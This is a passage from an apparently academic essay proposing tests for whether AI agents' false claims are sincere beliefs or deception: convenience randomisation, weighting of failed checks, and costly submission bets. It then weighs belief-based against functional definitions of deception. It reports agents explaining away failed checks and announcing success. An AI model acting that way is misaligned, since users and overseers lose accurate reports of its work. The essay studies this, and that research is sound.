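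Randomising which answer is convenient avoids the last problem. A researcher could give many agents the same data comparing methods A and B, telling half of them that their own team invented A and the other half that it invented B. The bias is

D = P(favours A | A is convenient) − P(favours A | B is convenient)

If 70 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second conclude that A is better, D is 25 percentage points. Honest mistakes would affect both groups equally, whatever the truth about A and B. The debating study compared debaters assigned to opposite sides for the same reason. To study beliefs that training itself produced, researchers would have to train copies towards opposite answers, as Howe and Carroll did with caution and risk. This is expensive for a large model. D shows only that convenience affects the conclusion, because an agent that lied for its team would produce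 the same 25 points as one that had convinced itself.

A third test checks whether a model gives good and bad news equal weight. Suppose an agent thinks its program has a 50 percent chance of working. It runs a check that a working program passes 80 percent of the time and a broken one passes 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should rise to 80 percent after a pass and fall to 20 percent after a failure. An agent that rises to 80 percent after a pass but falls only to 40 percent after a failure is giving bad news too little weight. Greenblatt saw agents dismiss failed checks as delays even when the delay signaled a problem. They were also reluctant to test whether a whole program worked, so a researcher should record which checks an agent chooses to run as well as how it responds to them.

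It can be reasonable to update less on failures if they really are less informative, for instance because the checking software often breaks. The researcher therefore has to know how reliable the check is and tell the agent. The test could also miss a belief that training installed directly, because an assistant that started out certain about 5G might still weigh new evidence quite evenly.

The last test makes the model act on its claim at a cost. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if it submits work that passes inspection, loses c points if the work fails, and gets 0 if it admits that the work isn't ready. If it thinks the work will pass with probability p, it should submit when

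p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the agent should submit only if it is more than 80 percent confident. If it tells the user it is 95 percent sure but declines to submit, its report doesn't match the confidence it acts on. If it submits every time and its work passes 60 percent of the time, it loses an average of 1 point per task but behaves as though it believes its reports.

Taking points from an agent that submits failing work resembles the paid estimates in the experiments on people, but points matter to a model only if its behaviour responds to them. Shapira and colleagues found that the behaviour of four recent models did respond to points in a similar choice. Even so, a trained habit of announcing success could carry over to the decision to submit, so an agent that keeps losing points may be indifferent to them rather than sincere in believing that its work succeeds.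 Somebody also still has to inspect the work to find out whether it fails.

### Whether a sincere falsehood can be deception

Ren and colleagues use a standard definition of lying, which is stating something you believe to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. Their test infers this intention from the situation instead of measuring it separately. By this definition, an assistant that believes the phone supports 5G and says so is mistaken but hasn't lied. Many people would say it hasn't deceived anyone either, because deception requires an intention to mislead.

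Deception can instead be defined by its effects. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, for example, does not depend on what the agent thinks. To distinguish reflexes from strategic deception, Hopkins and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work of a stick insect that gives observers a false belief without planning to. But the insect looks like a twig because its ancestors survived when predators mistook them for twigs. Similarly, if training strengthened a false claim about 5G because customers rewarded it, the claim exists because it misleads.

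One objection to the functional view is that it makes every popular error deceptive, even a common myth that a model picked up from its training text and that users happen to like hearing. A defender can reply that it matters whether the error depends on the reward. If the model would repeat the myth whichever answer raters preferred, the myth is an ordinary mistake, but if it would have learned the opposite falsehood under the opposite reward, the error serves to win approval. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training copies of the model with rewards for opposite answers, even when both copies are sincere.

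The functional view is more useful for deciding what to test, because a developer who cared only about lies could eliminate them by making a model believe everything it told customers. The definition based on belief is more useful for deciding what to fix. Training that rewards a model for admitting unwelcome facts might make it honest if it knows the truth, but a model with a false belief would need better evidence or further training on the facts, because asking it to be candid would not correct the belief.

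Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, treats tracking the truth and refusing to deceive oneself as part of honesty, alongside not deceiving others. By that standard, an agent that explains away failed checks until it believes its program works has been dishonest before it reports anything to the user. The standard is harder to apply when a change to the weights has installed the belief directly, because the model never mishandled any evidence and the fault lies with the people who chose what to reward.
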